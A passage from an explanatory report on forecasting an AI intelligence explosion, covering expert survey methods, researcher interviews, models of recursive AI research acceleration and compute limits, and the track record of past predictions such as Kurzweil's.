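In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This explanation is wrong because both questions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some survey respondents may have made the same mistake, which would explain part of the gap. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, and its human authors then checked the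 facts.)

Grace and colleagues point to two other differences. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about full automation comes after respondents have estimated when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and have thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. By then, they may have a particular hard-to-automate job in mind, whereas people who read "every task" may think of AI progress in general. Nobody has shown how much each difference contributes.

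The date for full automation is also less stable than the HLMI date. It moved back 28 years, from 2136 in the 2016 wave to 2164 in 2022, and then forward 48 years to 2116 a year later. Over the same two intervals, the HLMI date moved forward by one year and then by 13. Such large swings suggest that respondents have no settled view about when full automation will come.

The format of a question also affects the answers. Half of the respondents estimate how likely a milestone is to be reached within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimate how many years it will take to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Both formats should describe the same belief, but in 2023 the point at which HLMI became 50% likely was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that made the news.

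AI Impacts uses both question formats in every wave and combines the results. This makes comparisons between waves fairer, though it doesn't show which format is closer to what people believe. Even the longer of the two forecasts in 2023 was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The trend towards earlier dates is therefore better supported than any particular date, as Sarma and colleagues also conclude.

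Wording also affects estimates of risk. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the version of the question. Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in another 2023 study. According to Grace, they showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

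If this effect applied to AI researchers, a median of 5% would mean very little. Grace doubts that it does, because she knows of only one study that has found it. She also argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Finally, she points out that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give about the same figures as the rest, or slightly higher ones, although more thought should have corrected a simple mistake. This last argument is weaker than the other two, because people who already expect danger may be more inclined to think about it.

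The question about an intelligence explosion has its own framing problem, because it presents an argument that AI could speed up progress tenfold but no counterargument. Nobody knows how many respondents would still call the case "about even" if they had also read that experiments take time and chips are scarce.

### From thousands of answers to one date

AI Impacts fits a curve called a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable values, so it usually can't match all three answers exactly.

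The curve is also used to estimate probabilities for years that respondents were not asked about. If a respondent gives full automation a 20% chance within 50 years, the date when that chance reaches 50% must be estimated from the curve's assumed shape. In 2023, the combined date for a 50% chance of full automation was 93 years away, well beyond the longest period that respondents in this format usually considered.

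AI Impacts then takes the mean of all the curves, so the 2023 survey's published result, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, could reflect either mild uncertainty among many researchers or strong confidence among a few. If one researcher in ten were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2027 and the other nine gave it no chance, the mean would be 10%, although nobody in the group believed that figure, and the median would be 0%. Similarly, a few people who think HLMI will never come hold down the mean for years far in the future.

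Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and made three main changes. He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through every point a respondent gave. He used the median of the curves instead of the mean, though he said he was unsure which was better. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, giving the two questions equal weight.

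In his analysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The survey's original headline figure was a 50% chance by 2047. Most of the difference is probably because he included the occupation answers, which the headline figure had left out. The experts also disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

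Weighting the two questions equally is a choice too, and someone who thinks the task question is clearer could reasonably prefer the earlier date. Pooling the answers also doesn't explain why the two questions produce different dates. But Adamczewski's version does include the evidence from both questions. He also found that journalists and others had reported the HLMI figures far more widely than those for full automation.

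### When a forecast becomes a headline

VentureBeat, for example, explained both milestones in its article on the 2023 survey but based its headline on the earlier one, a 50% chance that AI would beat people at all tasks within 20 years. Other headlines presented the median of 5% as a finding that AI might wipe out humanity, although the question also covered people surviving but permanently losing power. Grace admits that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Portfolio was more careful with the 2024 results. It mentioned both outcomes in the summary below its headline and reported the response rate, the likely shortage of lab staff among respondents and the age of the data, which were more than 18 months old on publication.

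Survey results can become outdated quickly because the field changes so fast. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) warned that the University College London survey of 4,260 researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues dated from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived.

Organisers sometimes misdescribe their own results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. No official statistic will show which scenario has come true, so the institute asked respondents to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality.

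The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, and the institute reported the first figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader objected online that the closest match among three scenarios need not be a good match, so the report would have needed that qualification even if the figure were a probability. The reader's more serious objection was that the institute had asked for a share of votes, which is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

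Two panelists could both predict that rapid progress will get 23% of the vote, yet disagree about how likely it is. One thinks it has a 23% chance, and expects everybody to vote for that scenario if it happens and nobody to if it doesn't, so her average prediction is 23%. The other is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of his colleagues to overrate it and vote for the rapid scenario. The published average can't be used to tell these cases apart, so the probability the experts assign to rapid progress could be higher or lower than 23%.

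The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote its report and online summary. It now describes the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as a probability, saying that the experts gave the tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The institute had already confused votes with probabilities, but Gizmodo also equated the scenario with superintelligence. It then wrote that most of the experts disagreed that AI would get there by the end of the decade, but an average prediction of other people's votes doesn't show what most experts believe.

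Elsewhere, the survey gives better support to Gizmodo's broader point that the panel expected slower change than the heads of AI companies did. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

The LEAP figures that Portfolio reported are harder to misread, because they are direct forecasts of something measurable. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blogger who learned of LEAP from an article in The Economist, told his readers that it analyses "probabilistic forecasts". That description fits many of the panel's questions, but not the one behind the 23%.

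## What do researchers conclude in interviews, panels and joint papers?

Surveys show what AI researchers believe about an intelligence explosion but rarely why. Interviews, panels and jointly written papers give more of the reasoning, but they draw on much smaller groups, mostly of people already interested in the subject.

### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to talk about AI that does AI research, and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight had links to relevant workshops at two leading AI conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, including some made at MATS, the AI safety training programme that funded the study. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were at universities,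 and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Severin Field, the first author, read the transcripts and worked out the main themes alone. To sort the interviewees' positions into categories, the team gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the anonymised transcripts one at a time. Claude had to pick out the relevant quotations and choose a category, with "no clear position" as an option.

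No second person repeated the thematic coding, so nobody knows how often another reader would have agreed. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix also included whether the speaker worked at a lab or a university. This may have biased Claude towards reading professors' ambiguous answers as sceptical, which could have affected one of the study's main findings, the difference between labs and universities.

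Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people must have done both. In 18 interviews, people described automated research as a danger that makes other dangers worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. A steady speed-up could cause both problems, so naming the risk is compatible with doubting explosive growth.

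Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although another passage of the paper says that all but one accepted the possibility. Some of the other counts are also inconsistent, so the counts are best treated as approximate. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected labs to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal use. In the results, only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected this, and another six gave mixed answers.

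As reasons for doubt, people in 11 interviews mentioned a shortage of compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI, and people in five mentioned a shortage of data. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from deciding which research is worth doing, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform the field, so there is no easy way to train a model to find one. Two others thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was discarding the bad ones.

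A researcher at a frontier lab described the same difficulty as a threshold, arguing that once a model can reliably judge its own answers, progress no longer has to wait for people to judge them. Models had only recently begun to do this in a simple form.

### Labs and universities

All the interviewees at frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement. Most saw a fairly clear path from gradual gains to automated AI research. University researchers were more divided, and several named obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove.

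People from the labs attributed the difference to first-hand evidence. A former lab employee said insiders remembered objections from two and four years earlier and had watched them turn out to be false. Another lab researcher thought academics were less aware of what was happening than many politicians. Several people also said the subject was professionally risky at universities. One lab researcher said academics feared losing funding if they discussed it, and a PhD student said anyone who raised it might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

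Sceptics pointed out that labs answer to investors rather than peer reviewers, so they have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. University researchers, by contrast, remember decades of broken promises about AI, and peer review rewards them for finding fault. Lab staff said they are a self-selected group, because people who believe strongly in rapid progress often leave universities to join a lab.

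Self-selection alone could produce the whole divide, even if nobody learned anything from working in a lab or misled investors. Former employees are a possible check because they have seen the internal evidence and no longer depend on the company. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed, but there were only four, and some may have left because they already disagreed. Fear of ridicule could make academics sound more sceptical in public than they are in private.

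First-hand experience is also better evidence for some claims than for others. Someone who has spent four years at a lab knows how quickly the models improved, but has no experience of what happens after AI takes over the research, because that hasn't happened yet.

The divide between academics and researchers at frontier labs isn't complete. One professor saw no obstacle to AI doing a PhD student's work. One lab researcher rejected the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement and expected gradual change. A professor in China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away and that Chinese companies cared more about useful applications.

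Field and colleagues chose interviewees partly for their knowledge of the subject and deliberately included contrarians, so the figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers. They don't claim to have measured a consensus. The interviews also took place a year before the arguments of September 2026, by which time labs had begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI was doing.

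### Three panels in seventeen years

Panels publish one agreed text, so their conclusions are easy to quote, but readers cannot tell which members held which views. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), under its president Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The members met at Asilomar in California and reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over machines, but they wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. AI then contributed almost nothing to its own development, so the panel could assess Good's argument but had no feedback loop to measure.

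A second AAAI panel published its report in March 2025, with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence against one route to AGI, but only weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because someone could believe that AGI needs new methods and expect AI to help find them. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, because the labs keep changing their approach. Some respondents may have thought of larger language models but not of models that practise on problems with checkable answers.

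The International AI Safety Report 2026, by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that by 2030 AI progress might slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply, for example because AI had begun to speed up AI research. The last possibility had met with general scepticism in 2009, but the experts now told governments to consider it as one of the scenarios.

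### Twenty-two authors and a feedback loop

In September 2026 Horvitz and 21 co-authors made a much stronger statement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it now. By "explosion" they mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The authors include the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

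A list of 22 authors shows that the idea is respectable, but not how many researchers agree with it, since people who disagreed had no reason to sign. Six of the 22 also co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, so the two documents are not independent. The authors from frontier labs know the newest systems first-hand, but they also work for companies that benefit when people think those systems are powerful.

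The paper concentrates on software because better software can be used in research right away, without waiting for new chips. As AI systems improve, they do more of the research, which works like hiring a larger and faster staff. They then build better AI systems, which can do still more of the research.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large the AI staff could be by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 on a task lasting up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

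The estimate assumes expert-level systems that cost no more to run than today's, so it doesn't describe current models. The answers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey implied that tenfold progress would take almost ninety times as much research effort. On the estimate's assumptions, software could supply that much, at least at first.

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold the loop back:

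- Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work.
- Experiments need compute, and training needs data.
- Progress may have to wait for the few tasks that AI can't do.
- Some steps take time however many researchers there are. A large training run can last three months or more.

### What r means

The paper's main calculation concerns the first friction. It considers a company with a fixed stock of chips where AI does all the research. When the quality of the company's software doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, or the same number, each twice as effective. But by then new improvements are harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of doublings in software quality that each doubling of effort eventually produces.

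If r is 1, the larger staff makes up for the harder problems and every doubling takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, the staff grows faster than the difficulty and each doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, so progress slows but doesn't stop.

In the paper's model, r is λ divided by β, where λ is the gain from adding more researchers and β is the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. The growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A raised to the power λ − β, so it rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1.

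Chan and colleagues use estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the three gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software is already making training more efficient. The table shows their calculation for nine doublings.

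| Doubling of software quality | How long it takes | Time since full automation | Pace of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times today's |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.2 times |
| 6th | 1.1 months | 15 months | 5 times |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11 times |

Progress therefore reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half. If the pattern continued, infinitely many more doublings would fit into roughly the next two months. This would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, with infinite progress in finite time. Chan and colleagues reject that result as physically impossible and say r must fall below 1 at some point. They don't know how much progress would happen before then.

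The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth of this kind also requires the time for each trip round the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. From the third doubling onwards, each doubling in the table takes less time than a three-month training run. To keep to the schedule, a lab would have to improve models it had already trained, find much faster ways to train new ones or make several doublings in a single run. Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so an explosion and ordinary growth are not the only possibilities.

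The estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by the number of people publishing in each area. The estimates are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which there would be no acceleration. If β stayed at about 1 and r were 0.8, for example, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and the ninth would take more than a year.

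The true value of r could be higher or lower than estimated. The estimates mostly leave out improvements that labs make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r. But the estimates also come from years when compute grew very quickly, so they may credit software with progress that depended on more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a lab trains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when it has little. If chip supplies stopped growing, software research might suddenly look much less productive.

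### Could the chips run out?

The calculation of r ignores limits on compute, and including them could overturn the result. Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, but some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. The tests may therefore have to grow along with the best models.

Suppose a useful test takes 1% of the compute for a frontier training run, and a company has enough chips for 200 tests a year. It can't run more than 200, whether it has a thousand human researchers or ten million automated ones. More efficient software wouldn't help, because the company would use it to train a more capable model, and the tests would have to scale up with the model.

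Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments scale in this way, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion, even if the estimates of r are otherwise right. They think the question is still open because labs can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this better.

Experiments now use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while the final training of its products took 10%. But the estimate doesn't show whether a smarter researcher could learn the same things from fewer or smaller experiments.

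### How strong is the loop today?

Chan and colleagues start their calculation at full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, instead ask whether the present loop, in which people still do much of the work, can sustain itself. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep speeding up without adding human researchers or chips. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

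The first number is the return to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a more capable model increases research effort, which nobody has measured properly. The third is how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues put this at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score.

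For the product to exceed 1, the second number has to be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The best available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is probably too high. In another survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% a point over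 the same 16 points.

The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, software efficiency rises tenfold each year, not threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to 7%, and the fourfold gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that this acceleration has not yet begun therefore depends on choosing the lower of two published growth rates. Concluding that it has begun would depend on believing engineers' reports of their own productivity.

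Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues in agreeing that AI systems have not yet reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and add that newer systems are probably getting closer to it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The two groups disagree about the return to research effort, which one puts at about 1 and the other at 1.2 to 1.9.

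That gap is wider than it looks, because Chan and colleagues count only extra labour, while Cunningham and colleagues also count extra compute. Adding labour alone should produce a lower return than adding both, but the labour-only estimate is higher. The gap reflects a lack of data rather than a dispute between rival camps, since Whitfill helped produce the higher figures and is also one of Cunningham's co-authors. Both groups ask the labs to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

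Cunningham and colleagues also describe how progress could accelerate and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too.

An acceleration could also be limited to a few fields. Improving AI software may require only skills that are easy to test, such as writing faster code, and progress in those skills may not carry over to work where success is harder to judge. AI might then advance very quickly in mathematics and programming while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

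### Does AI research resemble the tests?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the rise of cheap solar power, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on an economics blog in September 2026, he writes that it would need to be five to ten times stronger. Taken at face value, the figures of 9% and 15% would leave a gap of less than twofold. The lowest productivity gain from the surveys, 1.4 times, would make the gap about sevenfold, so an estimate like Naam's is not extreme.

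His main evidence is an OpenAI report on how often its models finish research tasks without human help. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. AI models did much better in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on three-hour tasks.

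Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder for AI than the tests suggest, though he admits that the two sets of tasks differ. The lack of improvement up to July is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have given the models harder work as they got better. People may also step in to save time on tasks that the model would eventually have finished. Even so, the OpenAI figures describe real research, so they are more relevant to the feedback loop than scores on set problems.

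Naam and Chan also describe Anthropic's internal figures very differently. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of the research work under no more than general supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Naam points out that Anthropic's chart shows no tasks that AI completed entirely by itself. Both statements can be true, and together they are evidence that the loop is growing stronger but can't yet run without people.

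Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help one day. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from tools that make human researchers more productive to a runaway loop. The runaway loop is the only type he doubts AI will reach without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also thinks superhuman performance will come first in fields where a machine can check its own answers, such as chess or formal mathematics.

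Whether AI research is such a field may be the most important question in this dispute. Chan and colleagues say that it is digital and has "many clear measures of success". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares it to mathematics, in which AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. Cunningham and colleagues take a middle position, saying that it takes few resources to check whether a change makes a model run faster, but many to check whether a new design will be better at full scale. The interviewees who thought that choosing ideas would be harder for AI than testing them had made a similar distinction a year earlier.

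### A report from inside Anthropic

Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. That soon became harder to defend. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the same blog, quotes a METR report based on Anthropic's internal data. METR was confident that AI progress at Anthropic had accelerated in late 2025 for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%".

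Outsiders can't check this, because much of the data is private and progress is measured with Anthropic's own version of the index. The 80% figure is openly a guess. Woodhouse says in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, but his short post doesn't give the underlying figures. A doubling would be a large effect, but it wouldn't prove that the acceleration can sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power and staff may have been growing too.

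The same later post describes a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that supports both sides. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each further step has required more resources, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

Many forecasters nevertheless changed their minds after METR's report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several revised predictions, including one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who now thinks that AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz complains that the labs had been saying similar things about their own pace for months, and asks why people needed METR's staff to confirm it. The divide between labs and universities suggests that people find a claim from a company with something to sell more credible after an outsider has looked at the data.

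### A philosopher's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad published *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* in 2024, before most of this evidence existed. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, until it is far beyond the human level. He argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and that its supporters have provided little. Some of his reasons are also frictions that Chan and colleagues list: ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and resources are finite.

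He adds that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the inputs that produce it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady gains in playing strength. This objection applies to the assumption in Chan and colleagues' model that doubling the quality of software doubles the effective research staff. If it raised the staff by only 50%, r would have to be above about 1.7 for progress to accelerate, and the average estimate of 1.4 would be too low.

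Chan and colleagues themselves call the assumption "potentially questionable", but they say the error might go the other way. If a huge number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, a smarter system could be worth more than the model allows. Neither side has measured how much research a given gain in intelligence produces. Cunningham and colleagues say this relationship is poorly understood and prefer to measure what AI adds to research directly.

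Thorstad and Chan also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks it lies with people who predict an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary but argue that the stakes justify preparing. Their argument is about what governments should do and isn't evidence that an explosion is more likely.

Their definitions differ too. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace for six months and then slowed down, Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion, but it might fall well short of the long acceleration that Thorstad doubts.

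## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

An intelligence explosion has never happened, so neither the people who predict one nor the people who doubt it can point to past cases. But they and their predecessors have made many predictions whose deadlines have passed, including dates for human-level AI, descriptions of daily life in 2009 and guesses about the next year's AI test scores.

### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

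To score a forecast, an assessor needs a clear outcome, a date and a stated probability. Without the probability, a forecaster who was nearly certain gets the same mark as one who was guessing. Tournament organisers often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Assessors average scores over many questions because unlikely things do happen, so one bad score proves little.

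Few predictions about the singularity meet these conditions. In a talk in February 2005, Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." The journalist John Rennie examined this claim in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). The claim was false if taken literally. It could also be read loosely to mean that phones and other small devices would do much of a computer's work, but that was already true in 2005, because shops had sold BlackBerry and Treo smartphones since 2002. The prediction could hardly fail on this reading, so its success is not evidence of foresight.

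Kurzweil also expects a computer to pass the Turing test, by passing as human in conversation, by 2029. He has bet $20,000 on it against the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, cite this as a forecast that can be checked without rewording. They contrast it with another author's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, which readers can't check without first studying that author's paper to work out what would count as one.

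### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used forecasts collected by two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The researchers had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. For example, if a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.

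Armstrong's method can distort what people meant. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the method could put their predictions 50 years apart.

Forecasts of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled as non-expert. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too distant to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan, which doesn't support the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

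A predicted date can keep receding even when the reasoning behind it is sound. Someone who thinks AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will name a date about 20 years away whenever asked. Armstrong and Sotala also found the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and suspected that newer forecasts suffered from the same errors. But only predictions with fairly short horizons could have failed by 2012, since a forecast made in 1970 for 2050, for example, was still open.

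Armstrong and Sotala's claim that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and its possible entries included "expert authority", which roughly meant relying on an expert's intuition without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala had treated the forecasters with this entry as the experts, so Kurzweil, Good and three other people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

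Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by profession. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of that last group put AI more than 75 years away. The samples are tiny. AI Impacts' version of the data has only nine people in the "everyone else" category, so 13% is about one person. Still, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the field because they were optimistic. The same problem arises with staff at frontier labs today.

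Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, admitted the mistake but argued that experts are still poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. He pointed to their wide disagreement, the many failed predictions, and psychological research on when people develop real expertise. Wide disagreement implies large errors, because if two predicted dates are fifty years apart, at least one is wrong by 25 years or more. The psychological argument is mainly that people become good at predictions when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone predicting human-level AI may wait decades to find out.

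AI Impacts later cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and surveys that the original collection had counted as single predictions. Counting a survey as one prediction can give a misleading picture of the past. The six public predictions made before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists covered about ten times as many people, most of whom seem not to have expected human-level AI by 2014.

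Public statements may still lean towards early dates. AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though about half of the individual comparisons showed no clear difference. People with exciting views have more reason to publish them, so a reader who relies on quoted predictions will probably get earlier dates than the field as a whole would give.

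### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's forecasts are unusually easy to check because he made so many for particular years. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses the book as one of five cases.

Kurzweil first summarised how his predictions for 2009 had fared in a reply to a blogger, then published a longer defence, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Armstrong later recruited volunteers from the discussion site LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future to assess the predictions, and described the method in *Assessing Kurzweil: The Gory Details*. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine took part, making 531 judgments in all.

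| Assessor | Predictions counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's first count, quoted in IEEE Spectrum | 108 | 89 entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off, 1 wrong |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct, 3 wrong |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | Just under a third true, about a third unclear, about a third false |

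Kurzweil judged his own predictions entirely or essentially right 94% of the time in his first count and 86% in his second. Dan Luu notes in *Futurist Predictions* that others often repeat the 86% figure, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Diamandis founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, so his endorsement isn't independent.

The totals differ partly because assessors disagree about where one prediction ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that long-distance traffic would use "intelligent roads", though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil: The Results* counted this as two predictions, one false and one true. An assessor who counted it as a single prediction might mark it false.

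The assessors disagree mainly because some read Kurzweil's words more generously than others. He predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies.

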